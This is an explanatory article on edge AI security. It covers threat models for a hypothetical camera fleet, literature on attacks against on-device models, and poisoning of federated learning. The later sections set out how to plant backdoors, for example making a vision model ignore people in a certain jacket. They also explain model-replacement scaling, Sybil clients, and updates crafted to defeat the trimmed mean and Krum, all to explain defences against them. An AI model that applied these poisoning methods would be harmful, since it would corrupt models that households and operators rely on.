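# Security and safety of edge AI: attacks, countermeasures and social implications

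## What edge AI is and why it is exposed

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the device that collects the data. Examples include a phone that transcribes speech without contacting a server and a factory camera that detects faulty parts using its own processor. The name comes from network engineering, where the "edge" is the outer part of a network, where people and machines connect, far from the large data centres that make up the cloud. With cloud AI, the usual alternative, the device sends its data to one of these data centres and waits for the answer.

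Edge AI runs on hardware of widely varying size. The smallest devices are microcontrollers, single chips with a modest processor and very little memory, which are used in sensors and household appliances. Phones, cars and drones are in the middle. *SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to edge AI and the defences against them, even includes small data centres on factory premises. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, whose guidance on edge AI took effect in July 2026, uses a criterion that does not depend on size, which is where the system makes its decisions. A device that works out its answers locally is edge AI even if it relies on the cloud for updates or as a fallback.

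### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. To process a picture, the model multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the products and puts the sums through more rounds of the same kind until only a few numbers remain, such as one score for "pedestrian" and one for "no pedestrian". Running the model on a new input is called inference.

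To find a model's weights, a training program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Each step replaces a weight *w* with *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the rate at which the error grows as *w* grows and *η* is a small step size. After many steps, the weights encode the patterns in the examples, and sometimes traces of particular examples. This matters for security because the weights determine how the model behaves. An attacker can change what the system does by altering the weights, without editing its program, or can copy them and get most of what the developer paid for.

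Training takes far more computing power than inference, so developers usually train a model centrally and then install it on the devices. Wingarz and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the device then fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on its owner's private data.

Even a finished model may be too big for a small device. Quantisation shrinks it by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent sixteen values, so if the weights lie between −0.8 and 0.7, the developer can round each one to the nearest tenth, and 0.3172 becomes 0.3. The smaller of the two models that Apple announced for its devices in June 2026 has 3 billion weights, which would take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding can make the model less accurate, and Apple limits this loss with a form of training that takes the rounding into account.

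In federated learning, many devices, called clients, share the work of training a model. An aggregator, often a central server, sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it briefly on its own data and returns only the resulting update. The aggregator combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it out for the next round. The raw data stay on the clients, but Wingarz and colleagues stress that federated learning by itself guarantees no particular level of privacy, because an update can reveal a good deal about the data behind it.

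### Cloud, hybrid and local arrangements

Amazon's Echo speaker sits in the home, but its voice recognition runs in the cloud. Some owners could once keep the processing of voice commands on the device, but *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Amazon would withdraw this setting and send all recordings to its data centres from 28 March 2025. According to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*, Amazon explained the change by saying that its new generative features rely on the computing power of its cloud. A manufacturer can thus move inference off a device after selling it, and a buyer who chose a product because it worked locally cannot be sure that it will continue to do so.

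Apple's newer phones are hybrid, with two of the five models in the June 2026 family running on the device and three on servers. 9to5Mac's *Apple's new Foundation Models explained* (2026) reports that one of the three server models runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. According to Apple's privacy page, a model on the phone decides which notifications deserve priority, while a request for a generated picture sends the user's description to a server. The user sees one assistant and has to read the documentation to learn which requests leave the phone.

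A fully local system runs all its inference on the device. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on models that run on the user's own hardware, mentions language models that run inside a web browser. It also cites the smallest version of Whisper, a speech-transcription model, which takes up about 40 megabytes and can run on the user's machine, though its accuracy remains low. Running locally often reduces accuracy, which is why so many products end up hybrid.

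In return, the owner gets faster responses. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers almost three metres in a tenth of a second, so its pedestrian detector cannot depend on a connection that may be slow or missing. Local processing also saves bandwidth. A camera that streams video at 4 megabits a second sends about 43 gigabytes a day, while a camera that runs its own detector can send a short message for each event. The footage can also stay in the building, which matters to hospitals and banks that may not be allowed to send records elsewhere.

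Edge AI can keep data on the device, but the Canadian Centre warns that it does not guarantee privacy and notes that many devices arrive with cloud services switched on by default. It also doubts that edge AI is always cheaper, since the owner pays for hardware, energy and maintaining a fleet of devices.

### Users, service providers and operators

Wingarz and colleagues distinguish three roles. The user requests an inference and receives the result. A user may be a person or an automated process, such as a production line that checks its own goods. The AI service provider creates the model, which includes choosing the training data and deciding what the model is for. The operator runs the hardware used for training or inference.

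In a cloud service, the roles of user, service provider and hardware operator are fairly distinct. A household that talks to an Echo is the user, and Amazon fills the other two roles. The division is less clear on a phone, because the manufacturer built the model but the customer owns and maintains the machine that does much of the inference. One person can also fill all three roles. Someone who downloads an open model to her laptop, fine-tunes it on her own letters and asks it to draft replies is the user and the hardware operator, and retraining the model has made her a service provider too.

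One advantage of her position is that no company sees her letters. But a cloud provider can employ people to watch for intrusions, test new versions and install repairs, whereas she must do all of this herself and may not know that the tasks exist. Security work also commonly assumes that the operator is on the defender's side, which may not hold when each user is an operator. A company that ships a valuable model to a million phones has a million operators, any of whom might try to copy it.

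### What security and safety mean here

Security engineers traditionally work towards three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that only authorised people can change it, and availability means that it works when needed. All three apply to a hospital scanner that uses an AI model to mark suspicious areas on an image. An attacker could breach confidentiality by copying the model, integrity by altering its weights so that the scanner overlooks certain tumours, or availability by flooding the scanner with work until it stalls.

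Privacy overlaps with confidentiality but concerns people, and a system can violate it while keeping every file secret. For example, if an outsider can tell from the scanner's outputs that a patient's images were in the training data, that patient has lost some privacy even though nobody opened the hospital's archive.

The 2024 survey by Wingarz and colleagues treats safety differently from earlier surveys. Engineers often use the word to mean dependability, which is a system's ability to keep working correctly when a component fails or an unusual input arrives. The survey instead uses the dictionary definition, protection from danger or harm, and counts a "negative social development" that damages people as harm. They argue that a perfectly dependable system can still hurt people. Language models, for instance, often choose wrong and stereotypical genders when they translate. A translation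 earpiece with this flaw would pass every reliability test and still misdescribe people.

The wider definition also connects safety to security, because an attacker who can corrupt training can make a model prejudiced as well as make it malfunction. However, it makes safety harder to assess. An engineer can test dependability against a specification, but deciding what counts as social harm requires a judgement about values on which regions and groups differ. The survey takes its list of harms, which includes toxic language and dangerous advice, from a review of safety tests for language models, and describes them all as relevant to edge AI in general. That claim fits reasonably well for the small language models that now run on phones, but it seems too broad for a microcontroller that listens for worn bearings, which produces neither language nor advice.

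### Four sources of difficulty

Wingarz and colleagues give four reasons why AI is harder to secure at the edge than in a data centre. They drew these reasons from the literature and measured nothing, so the list does not show how much each one matters in practice.

Mixed hardware is first on their list. A defence that works on one device may not run on another, so the owner of a varied fleet must either maintain several defences or settle for one that the weakest device can run. Even devices from a single manufacturer differ in what they can run. Engadget's *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate* reports that the September 2026 operating system runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11, but the new assistant needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro.

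The defender also has no control over the clients or what people feed into them. A cloud service can inspect every request it receives. At the edge, whoever stands in front of the camera or holds the phone chooses the input, perhaps with nobody watching. If the devices train a shared model and anyone may join, an attacker can enrol fake clients without breaking into existing ones.

Developers also have incomplete control over training. In federated learning, each client does part of the training where the developer cannot see it, and the aggregator may belong to a third party or be one of several in a hierarchy. A manufacturer largely avoids this problem by training the model centrally and shipping it with fixed weights, which the Canadian Centre describes as the usual practice. The problem returns once an owner fine-tunes the model. Wingarz and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning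 for a harmless purpose unintentionally overwrote a model's safety training.

The last difficulty is that many devices have little memory, processing power or bandwidth left for security after doing their main job. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an earlier survey of microcontrollers, which found that several robust protections, including the standard encryption for internet traffic, need more computation than these chips can provide. This shortage makes the other problems worse, because a defence that has to run on every device in a mixed fleet has to fit the one with the fewest resources.

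### Does moving to the edge widen or narrow the attack surface?

An attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can try to get in. The two surveys appear to contradict each other on whether edge AI makes it larger or smaller. Wingarz and colleagues write that edge AI has a broader attack surface than centralised AI, because attackers can also reach models on the devices and the intermediate models that pass between them during training. Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that running inference locally reduces exposure to network attacks and narrows the surface to the device itself.

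The two papers disagree mostly because they differ in scope. The 2024 survey covers both training and inference, and much of it is about federated learning. The 2026 review covers only a finished model running on one device, which exchanges no training updates that an attacker could intercept or corrupt. Each claim is reasonable for the system it describes, but it is more useful to ask who gains access and who loses it.

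| Attacker | When inference moves from the cloud to the device | When the devices also train together |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on the network | Loses the requests and answers | Gains a chance to intercept model updates |
| Intruder or dishonest employee at the provider | Loses the pooled requests of all users, but may still tamper with software updates | Gains a view of the clients' updates if the aggregator leaves them readable |
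| Thief, or an owner who turns against the manufacturer | Gains the stored model, the memory and the hardware | Gains the power to falsify local training |
| Malicious program with high privileges on the device | Gains the model and the user's inputs | Gains the local training data and the power to alter updates |
| Fake or hijacked client | Has no part to play | Gains influence over the model that everyone receives |

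Keeping data on the device protects against eavesdroppers less than it seems to, since a well-run cloud service encrypts its traffic anyway. It protects substantially against intruders at the provider. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's account of its server system, notes that data held only on users' devices are scattered by definition. An intruder who could once read everyone's requests after a single break-in must now break into each device separately.

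The model itself has no such protection. If every phone of a given type carries the same weights, an attacker who opens one phone has the model for all of them and can study it at leisure to find inputs that fool the rest. Tsiatsikas and colleagues recognise that anyone with physical or privileged access may copy a complete model from storage, which is hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that the attack surface narrows. They also suggest that federated learning makes such theft much harder because it splits the model among the participants. But by their own description, the server sends the combined model back to every node, so in ordinary federated learning each client holds a full copy.

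Hybrid products, which the Canadian Centre regards as common, have both sets of problems. Their owners must defend the device against whoever holds it, and must also protect the link and the servers for every request that leaves the device. Only a device that works alone therefore gets the full benefit of the narrowing that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe, and even that device has to accept an update from outside when its maker finds a flaw.

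## Deciding what to protect and from whom

No defender can block every attack on every device, so defenders start with a threat model, a written account of what needs protection, who might attack it and how. *Towards Energy-Efficient and Secure Edge AI* (Shafique, Marchisio and colleagues, 2021) defines it by the attacker's capabilities and goals "under realistic assumptions". A defender can build one in four steps: list the devices and models, rank them by the consequences of failure, work out what access each attacker has, and then choose protections. Encrypted storage can stop a thief from copying a model, but it doesn't stop a stranger from holding a misleading pattern in front of the camera, so a defender who skips the third step may choose the wrong protection.

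### Listing and ranking the devices

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that an organisation start by searching for every edge system that contains any form of AI, including plain if-then rules. Rules belong on the list because an attacker can cause harm by editing them. In the Centre's example, someone raises a pressure alarm's trigger from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. For each entry, the organisation records what the system does, what could happen if it fails, whether it affects anything physical, whether a person can take over, and whether it is fully local, hybrid or federated. The organisation reviews the list whenever a product gains a new AI feature.

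Next, the organisation sorts the systems into three risk tiers: safety-critical, business-critical and operational. The guidance does not define the boundaries, but a sensible reading is that a failure can injure someone in the first tier, seriously damage the organisation in the second, and is a nuisance in the third. The tier depends on how people use a device as well as on what it is. A camera that announces parcels is operational, but it becomes safety-critical if a family relies on it to notice that a grandparent has fallen.

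The Centre then suggests choosing one real device and answering four questions about it. What does it decide by itself? Which inputs influence those decisions? What happens if it fails or an attacker compromises it? What is the fallback if the AI stops working or can no longer be trusted?

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 home cameras, each running two models. A vision model with 5 million weights, stored at 8 bits each, detects people, animals and parcels. It takes up 5 megabytes. The cameras train it through federated learning, with 100 taking part in each round. A language model with 3 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, writes short descriptions of events for the owner and carries out spoken or typed commands, such as "stop recording until six". The manufacturer obtained the language model from a supplier.

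The camera decides on its own whether to send an alert, how to describe an event and whether to obey a command. These decisions depend on images and sound, as well as the stored weights, software updates, settings and other cameras' contributions to training. Settings are easy to overlook. If the camera sends an alert whenever the score for "person" exceeds 0.6, an attacker with access to its software can stop these alerts by raising the threshold to 1, without changing either model.

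If the camera fails, the owner may miss a burglar, or a stranger may get to watch the living room. Recording video and sending an alert at any movement is a reasonable fallback for a missed burglar, and the camera can do both without a model. A leak has no fallback because nobody can take back footage that strangers have seen. The fleet is business-critical for the manufacturer, since a single flaw may affect all 10,000 homes.

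The Centre advises organisations to strengthen integrity checks and monitoring if the inputs are weak, and to prioritise safety mechanisms, network separation and human override if the consequences are severe and the fallback is poor. By that rule, the manufacturer should deal with leaks before it improves the burglar detector. However, the four questions do not cover who would want to compromise the device or what that person can reach, and this access determines whether a given attack is possible.

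### Ordering attackers by access

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker by knowledge, capabilities and goal. Knowledge is what the attacker can see, such as the training data or the weights, and capabilities are what the attacker can change, such as the inputs or the training labels. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the weights, and black-box if the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. On an edge device, knowledge and capabilities depend largely on how much access the attacker has to the hardware and software.

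An attacker who can only send inputs to the device has the least access. Anyone who walks past the camera or speaks near its microphone can do this, but they learn little about the result because the alert goes to the owner's phone.

A malicious app with ordinary permissions can flood the models on the same device with work or measure the timing of their use of shared hardware. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that some side-channel attacks only require running code on the same device, so an attacker does not always need a laboratory. An app with high privileges can also read the model weights and the footage.

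An owner with full control can copy the storage, change the software and experiment for months. The simplest way to get this access is to buy a camera. A burglar who wants to fool a neighbour's camera can buy the same type and test disguises at home, where the alerts come to his own phone. If he can also read the weights from its storage, he can carry out a white-box attack.

An attacker with laboratory equipment can measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation, or disturb its supply voltage until it miscalculates. These attacks matter most when the manufacturer has locked the device's storage, because otherwise an ordinary owner can copy the model far more easily.

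Someone who takes part in training can influence the model on every camera without having access to anyone else's. Each camera in the example takes part once in 100 rounds on average. An attacker who controls 100 of the 10,000 cameras therefore has an average of one camera in each round, and a 64 per cent chance of having at least one in any round. Whoever runs the aggregator also belongs in this group, because they receive the updates.

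Suppliers can compromise a camera before it reaches its buyer. Shafique and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they occur, which is useful here because it draws attention to training tools and chip design as well as the finished product. The supplier of the language model could deliver it with a backdoor, or a chip manufacturer could add a hidden circuit, and either would affect every camera in the fleet.

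Ordinary network intruders can gain several of these positions remotely. *3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes an extra chip layer that monitors an edge AI processor, and lists password cracking, intercepted communications and compromised software updates among the threats. Someone who guesses the password to an owner's account may gain much of that owner's control, and someone who corrupts the update server can reach the same devices as the supplier. A threat model that covers only attacks on AI models would miss both intrusions.

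### Matching attackers to attacks

Tsiatsikas and colleagues sort attacks against on-device models into six categories. Physical attacks exploit the hardware, often through a side channel. Intellectual property attacks copy the model. Adversarial attacks alter inputs to cause wrong outputs, and data privacy attacks recover personal information from the model or its inputs. Integrity attacks tamper with the model or the software around it. Availability attacks exhaust the device's computing power or battery.

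The categories overlap because "physical" describes a method and "intellectual property" describes what the victim loses. An attack that reads the weights from a chip's radiation belongs to both. The review assigns each paper to the category of its main technical method, and its overview table lists backdoors under both adversarial and integrity attacks. This works for sorting papers, but a defender should list every loss that an attack could cause. The table below lists these losses for the example camera and counts backdoors and poisoned training as integrity attacks.

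| Attacker | Possible attacks on the example cameras | Categories | Protections to consider first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender of inputs | Wears a pattern that hides a person from the vision model, or speaks a command to the language model | Adversarial | Tests with manipulated inputs; confirmation of important commands |
| Malicious app | Overloads the models or times their use of hardware; with high privileges, takes weights and footage or changes the alert threshold | All except adversarial | Separation between apps and models; limits on requests |
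| Owner with full control | Copies both models, searches them for traces of other people's data, and uses the weights to plan attacks on other cameras | Intellectual property, data privacy, adversarial, integrity | Storage encryption tied to each device; signed models |
| Person with laboratory equipment | Recovers weights or keys from a locked chip, or makes it miscalculate | Physical, intellectual property, integrity | Hardware with protection against measurement and disturbance |
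| Training participant | Teaches the vision model to ignore people in a certain jacket; as aggregator, learns about a home from its updates | Integrity, data privacy | Control over enrolment; checks on updates; secure aggregation |
| Supplier | Delivers a language model with a backdoor, or a corrupted update | Integrity, data privacy | Records of each component's origin; tests before release |

None of the six categories covers harm that occurs without an attacker, such as a description that insults a visitor. The manufacturer has to add such harms to its list separately.

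Even this short table contains more work than most manufacturers could pay for at once. Grosse and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders both weigh costs against benefits. A defence is worth buying if

*C* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*,

where *C* is its cost, *L* is the loss from a successful attack, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of such an attack without and with the defence. Suppose that encrypting the models costs 2 dollars a camera, or 20,000 dollars for the fleet, and that a copied model would cost the manufacturer 400,000 dollars in lost sales. If encryption cuts the chance of theft from 10 to 4 per cent, it saves 24,000 dollars on average and is worth buying. If it cuts the chance from 5 to 2 per cent, it saves only 12,000 dollars and is not. The calculation is of little help with safety-critical systems, where the loss may be someone's life, and elsewhere it depends on probabilities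 that the manufacturer has to estimate.

### What the surveys cover

Published surveys are of limited help with those estimates because they count papers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work from January 2019 to December 2025. Their query about attacks returned 192 papers, and their query about defences returned 80. After removing duplicates and unsuitable papers, they kept 17 on attacks and 44 on defences.

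| Category | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 6 | 0 |
| Intellectual property | 4 | 27 |
| Data privacy | 2 | 10 |
| Physical | 2 | 3 |
| Integrity | 2 | 3 |
| Availability | 1 | 0 |

About two thirds of the defences protect intellectual property, and none counters adversarial or availability attacks. A camera manufacturer that chose its protections from this collection would protect its own investment well but leave its customers exposed to adversarial attacks such as the burglar's patterned jacket. Only five defence papers cover language models, all from 2024 and 2025.

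The reviewers' search probably exaggerates the gap. Both queries return only papers whose title, abstract or keywords contain one of five phrases, including "on-device inference", "mobile AI" and "TinyML" (machine learning on microcontrollers). They miss a paper on hiding from security cameras if it uses none of these phrases. The attack query includes "adversarial", but the defence query includes "trusted execution", "obfuscation" and "differential privacy" without "robustness" or "adversarial training". A defence paper could still match the general word "defence", but the specific terms favour protections against theft and leaks.

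The reviewers also required each paper to target inference. This may have excluded adversarial training, which hardens a model against manipulated inputs before deployment and which Wingarz and colleagues list among the countermeasures for edge AI. The count of zero also depends on how the reviewers sorted the papers they included. They describe one system, FakeNN, as a defence against both model theft and adversarial attacks, yet they count no adversarial defences. The count is therefore good evidence that specialists in on-device inference have neglected the problem, but usable defences may still exist.

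Some of the totals also disagree. The number of works is 71 in the introduction but 61 in the selection table. The defences in the four categories add up to 43, not the stated 44. The share that protects intellectual property is "half" in the abstract and "around two thirds" in the conclusion, while 27 out of 44 is 61 per cent. These discrepancies do not change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

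The exclusion of federated training matters more for the example camera, although one of the 17 attack papers concerns a curious server in federated learning. The manufacturer can turn to the survey by Wingarz and colleagues for the missing part, but they describe no search procedure comparable to the one in the later review. If their survey does not mention a threat, a reader cannot tell whether researchers have neglected it or Wingarz and colleagues left it out.

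### How real attackers behave

The number of papers on an attack reflects researchers' interests, which may differ from what attackers do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of this difference. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how strongly each part of an input, such as a pixel, affects the model's error. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient and then alter the pixels that affect the error most. Much research on adversarial examples uses this method.

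*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* first reports a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, which found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. A security company then gave the researchers data from its working detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that trick people into revealing passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples, the great majority of which were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found evasion techniques that had been common knowledge for decades. The paper's project page has screenshots of 100 evasive pages, so others can check this description.

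Facebook's spam filter, another of their cases, suggests why attackers may not bother with calculations. Its first layers block attacks that need many attempts. The filter uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. Results also take time to appear, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change to a message helped. The researchers also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. The number of queries, the usual measure of effort in this research, does not account for the time that people spend.

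Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that actual attackers use simple tactics. The evidence supports this for phishing and spam, but the title claims more than they showed, and they end their presentation with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The phishing data also include only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A successful gradient attack might have made the detector confidently wrong, and the sample would not have included that page.

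*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of machine learning practitioners, found cases of evasion and poisoning, though fewer than of ordinary security incidents. Grosse and colleagues later asked 271 practitioners what access outsiders have to their data and models. All six of the most studied attacks were possible in practice, but researchers often assume that attackers can alter more training data or send more queries than companies allow. The team recruited through personal contacts and online communities, so the respondents may not represent the industry. Their answers about access also show only which attacks are possible, not how often they happen.

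*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) challenges the idea that defenders can ignore gradient attacks because criminals do not use them. It argues that an attacker could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat, following much the same strategy without calculating gradients. This is an assumption about attackers, and the paper offers no observed case. Still, it is a good reason to treat gradient attacks as a test for weaknesses that someone may find by a slower method.

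Random search requires feedback from the model. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews cases from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of real incidents and attacks by authorised testers. In the typical case, the attacker first gets this feedback by finding a way to send the model unlimited queries and see the results. Facebook can restrict such feedback, but a camera manufacturer cannot, because anyone who buys a camera can query it as often as they like without the company noticing.

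The same difference limits how far *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies to edge devices. It argues that a real attacker has neither the weights of a deployed network intrusion detector nor a way to query it, and that simple blind changes to the traffic are more practical. This is plausible for a detector inside a company's network. At the edge, the buyer can query the model and often has its weights, as researchers have shown by extracting models from phone apps.

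Recent claims about incidents are stronger than the evidence for them. The 2026 paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues, whose phishing data date from July 2022, for its statement that no real intruder is known to have used gradients. Kurshan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that attacks on edge AI had become more frequent, varied and severe, but gave no figures. The manufacturer cannot get a probability for its calculation from either claim.

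The manufacturer can still set priorities by comparing the effort each attack takes. Guessing a password, covering the lens or shouting a command requires no knowledge of AI, so the manufacturer should deal with these attacks first. Inexpensive measures may be enough for some of them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) recommends auditing a model's predictions and restricting how the system uses them. For the camera, such a restriction could prevent spoken commands from deleting footage. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

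Poisoned training and corrupted updates come next, because one successful attack can affect all 10,000 homes. When the manufacturer tests its vision model, it should assume that the attacker has bought a camera and knows the weights, even if no burglar has yet done both. Expensive protection against attacks that use laboratory equipment can wait until easier ways of copying the models no longer work.

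## Keeping poisoned contributions out of shared training

An attacker can corrupt the example cameras' shared vision model through the averaging step of federated learning, without breaking into the manufacturer's servers. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced this step as part of a method called federated averaging.

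### One round of federated averaging

In each round, the server picks clients at random and collects the new weights that they have trained in a few passes over their own data. It then takes a weighted average,

*w*′ = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … + *n*ₘ*w*ₘ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₘ),

where *w*ₖ stands for the weights from client *k* and *n*ₖ for the number of examples it trained on.

Suppose the cameras learn from owners who correct wrong alerts, and one weight in the vision model is 0.50. Suppose also that only three cameras take part. They train on 100, 300 and 600 images and return 0.52, 0.48 and 0.51 for that weight. The server averages these values in proportion to the image counts, so the new value is 0.1 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.502. It does the same for the other 4,999,999 weights and starts the next round with the result. The server never receives the images, so it cannot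 check how many each camera actually used.

In the real fleet, 100 cameras take part in each round. If an attacker controls 1 per cent of the fleet, the probability that none of the 100 belongs to the attacker is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the probability that a round contains at least one of the attacker's cameras is about 63 per cent. The threat model's figure of 64 per cent is slightly higher because the server never picks the same camera twice in a round.

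### What the attacker has to control

Data poisoning requires the least access to the device. An owner could label every visitor a cat in the camera's app, and the camera's unmodified software would turn those false labels into a harmful update. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse at everything, while a targeted one affects only one or a few classes. Wingarz and colleagues consider targeted attacks stealthier because overall accuracy hardly changes. They also note that a model tends to recover once the poisoning stops, so the attacker's clients have to stay active through at least the later part of training.

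Model poisoning requires the attacker to control the client's software. The attacker can then train the model in any way and edit the update before sending it, so the update can include changes that no set of training images would produce.

Both methods can plant a backdoor. For example, the attacker might want the vision model to overlook anyone wearing a certain jacket but otherwise work normally. The manufacturer's tests would not detect the backdoor unless they happened to include the jacket.

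In a Sybil attack, the attacker enrols fake clients, which do not need any data. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes a simple version in which the fake clients repeatedly push the shared model towards a model the attacker has chosen. They subtract the shared model's current weights from the chosen model's weights, multiply the difference by a large factor and submit the result.

### How one update can replace the average

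Multiplying an update works because the server divides by a number that the attacker can often guess. If all 100 cameras in a round have equally many images, the formula for federated averaging becomes

*w*′ = *w* + (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*₁₀₀) / 100,

where *u*ₖ is the change that camera *k* proposes. Suppose the attacker has camera 1 and wants the shared model to have the weights *x*. The attacker submits *u*₁ = 100(*x* − *w*), and the division by 100 leaves

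*w*′ = *x* + (*u*₂ + … + *u*₁₀₀) / 100.

Late in training, honest participants' changes are small and point in different directions, so they nearly cancel out and *w*′ is close to *x*. To move a weight from 0.50 to 0.58, the attacker submits a change of 8.

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) derived this attack and named it model replacement. They tested it on an image classifier with 100 simulated clients, 10 of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars as birds if the picture had a particular feature, such as green paint on the car or a striped wall in the background. After one malicious client took part in one round, the model made this mistake almost every time, while its accuracy on its main task stayed the same. The backdoor then gradually faded. The team measured the backdoor's success on 1,000 rotated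 and cropped versions of only three pictures for each feature, so it may work less reliably on new pictures.

They also trained a next-word prediction model with about 83,000 clients. An attacker who controlled 8 of them, or 0.01 per cent, could make the model suggest a chosen word about half the time. An attacker who only poisoned data needed far more clients, although the paper gives two different figures: 400 in its introduction and 2.5 per cent, or about 2,000, in its results.

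*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than an attack in which several clients add a backdoor gradually over many rounds, because model replacement assumes a more powerful attacker.

Limiting the size of updates removes most of the advantage an attacker gains by multiplying its update. In norm clipping, the server measures the length of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and shrinks any update longer than a limit *τ* to length *τ*. One camera in 100 can then move the shared model by at most *τ*/100. Suppose that honest updates have a length of about 1, *τ* is 1, and the attacker's model lies at a distance of 2 from the current one. The attacker could cover this distance in one round without clipping, but a clipped update covers only 0.01, a two-hundredth of the way,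 and honest training may undo even that before the server picks the attacker's camera again.

Clipping slows an attacker down but does not stop the attack, because an attacker who knows the limit can scale an update to fit just inside it, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe. The server also has to cap *n*ₖ, the number of images a camera reports. Otherwise, an attacker can claim a million images and regain the influence lost through clipping.

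### Choosing which updates to trust

The server can also replace the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose five cameras propose changing a weight by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 8. The average is 1.616, but the median, the middle value, is 0.02. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.023. The server repeats this for every weight.

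Krum, another such rule, compares whole updates. If 100 clients take part and the server expects at most 20 to be malicious, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its 78 nearest neighbours. It then uses only the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages the chosen updates.

These rules can lower accuracy or add a lot of computation even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared them with plain averaging on an image classifier trained by 1,000 clients. Plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6 per cent accuracy, while the median reached 84.2 per cent and Krum only 46.9. Multi-Krum reached 86.2 per cent, but it has to compare every pair of updates. With 5,000 clients in a round, which the paper gives as the upper end for production systems, that means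 about 12.5 million comparisons between updates that are each as large as the model.

Filtering out unusual updates may also disadvantage households that differ from most. A camera that often records a person in a wheelchair may return an update unlike the others, and taking the median can discard the part of that update most useful for training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues similarly argue that because federated learning is meant to draw on diverse data, the server should accept updates that differ from the rest.

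Anomaly detection tries to identify malicious updates by their direction, their distance from other updates or their effect on a set of test images. *FIDELIS* (2025) uses a separate "judge model" to detect them. In simulations with 50 to 150 clients, a quarter of them malicious, it caught about 95 to 100 per cent of malicious updates in most runs of at least six training passes. The shared model stayed accurate when up to 35 per cent of clients were malicious. However, a detector also has to withstand attackers who know how it works. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a malicious model to minimise both its error on the task and its anomaly score, and it evaded even fairly sophisticated detectors. Anomaly detection also usually requires the server to see each update, which conflicts with hiding updates for privacy.

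Some defences therefore move the check to the clients. The server sends out the new model, and several cameras test it on their own images and vote on whether to accept it. Wingarz and colleagues doubt that this is reliable against a wide range of attackers or that many edge devices have the resources for it. It would also do little against the jacket backdoor, because honest cameras have no pictures of the jacket. Their tests would reveal nothing wrong, and they would approve the model.

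Restricted enrolment is the most direct defence against fake clients. The manufacturer can put a secret key in each camera at the factory and accept only one update per key per round. An attacker may still extract a key from a camera and use it elsewhere, but has to buy another camera for each additional fake client.

### Attacks designed for the defences

Researchers call rules such as Krum and the median "Byzantine-robust", where "Byzantine" describes participants that may fail or lie in any way. The rules have mathematical guarantees, but *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can do great damage even when those guarantees hold.

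To attack the trimmed mean, the attacker estimates whether honest training would raise or lower each weight, then pushes it the other way. If honest training would lower a weight and 20 of 100 clients are malicious, the attacker submits 20 values just above the highest honest one. The server trims the 20 highest values, which are all malicious, and the 20 lowest, which are all honest, so the average of the remaining 60 is too high. Against Krum, the attacker makes the 20 malicious updates nearly identical. Each then has 19 very close neighbours, which reduces its total distance to its nearest neighbours and makes Krum more likely to choose it.

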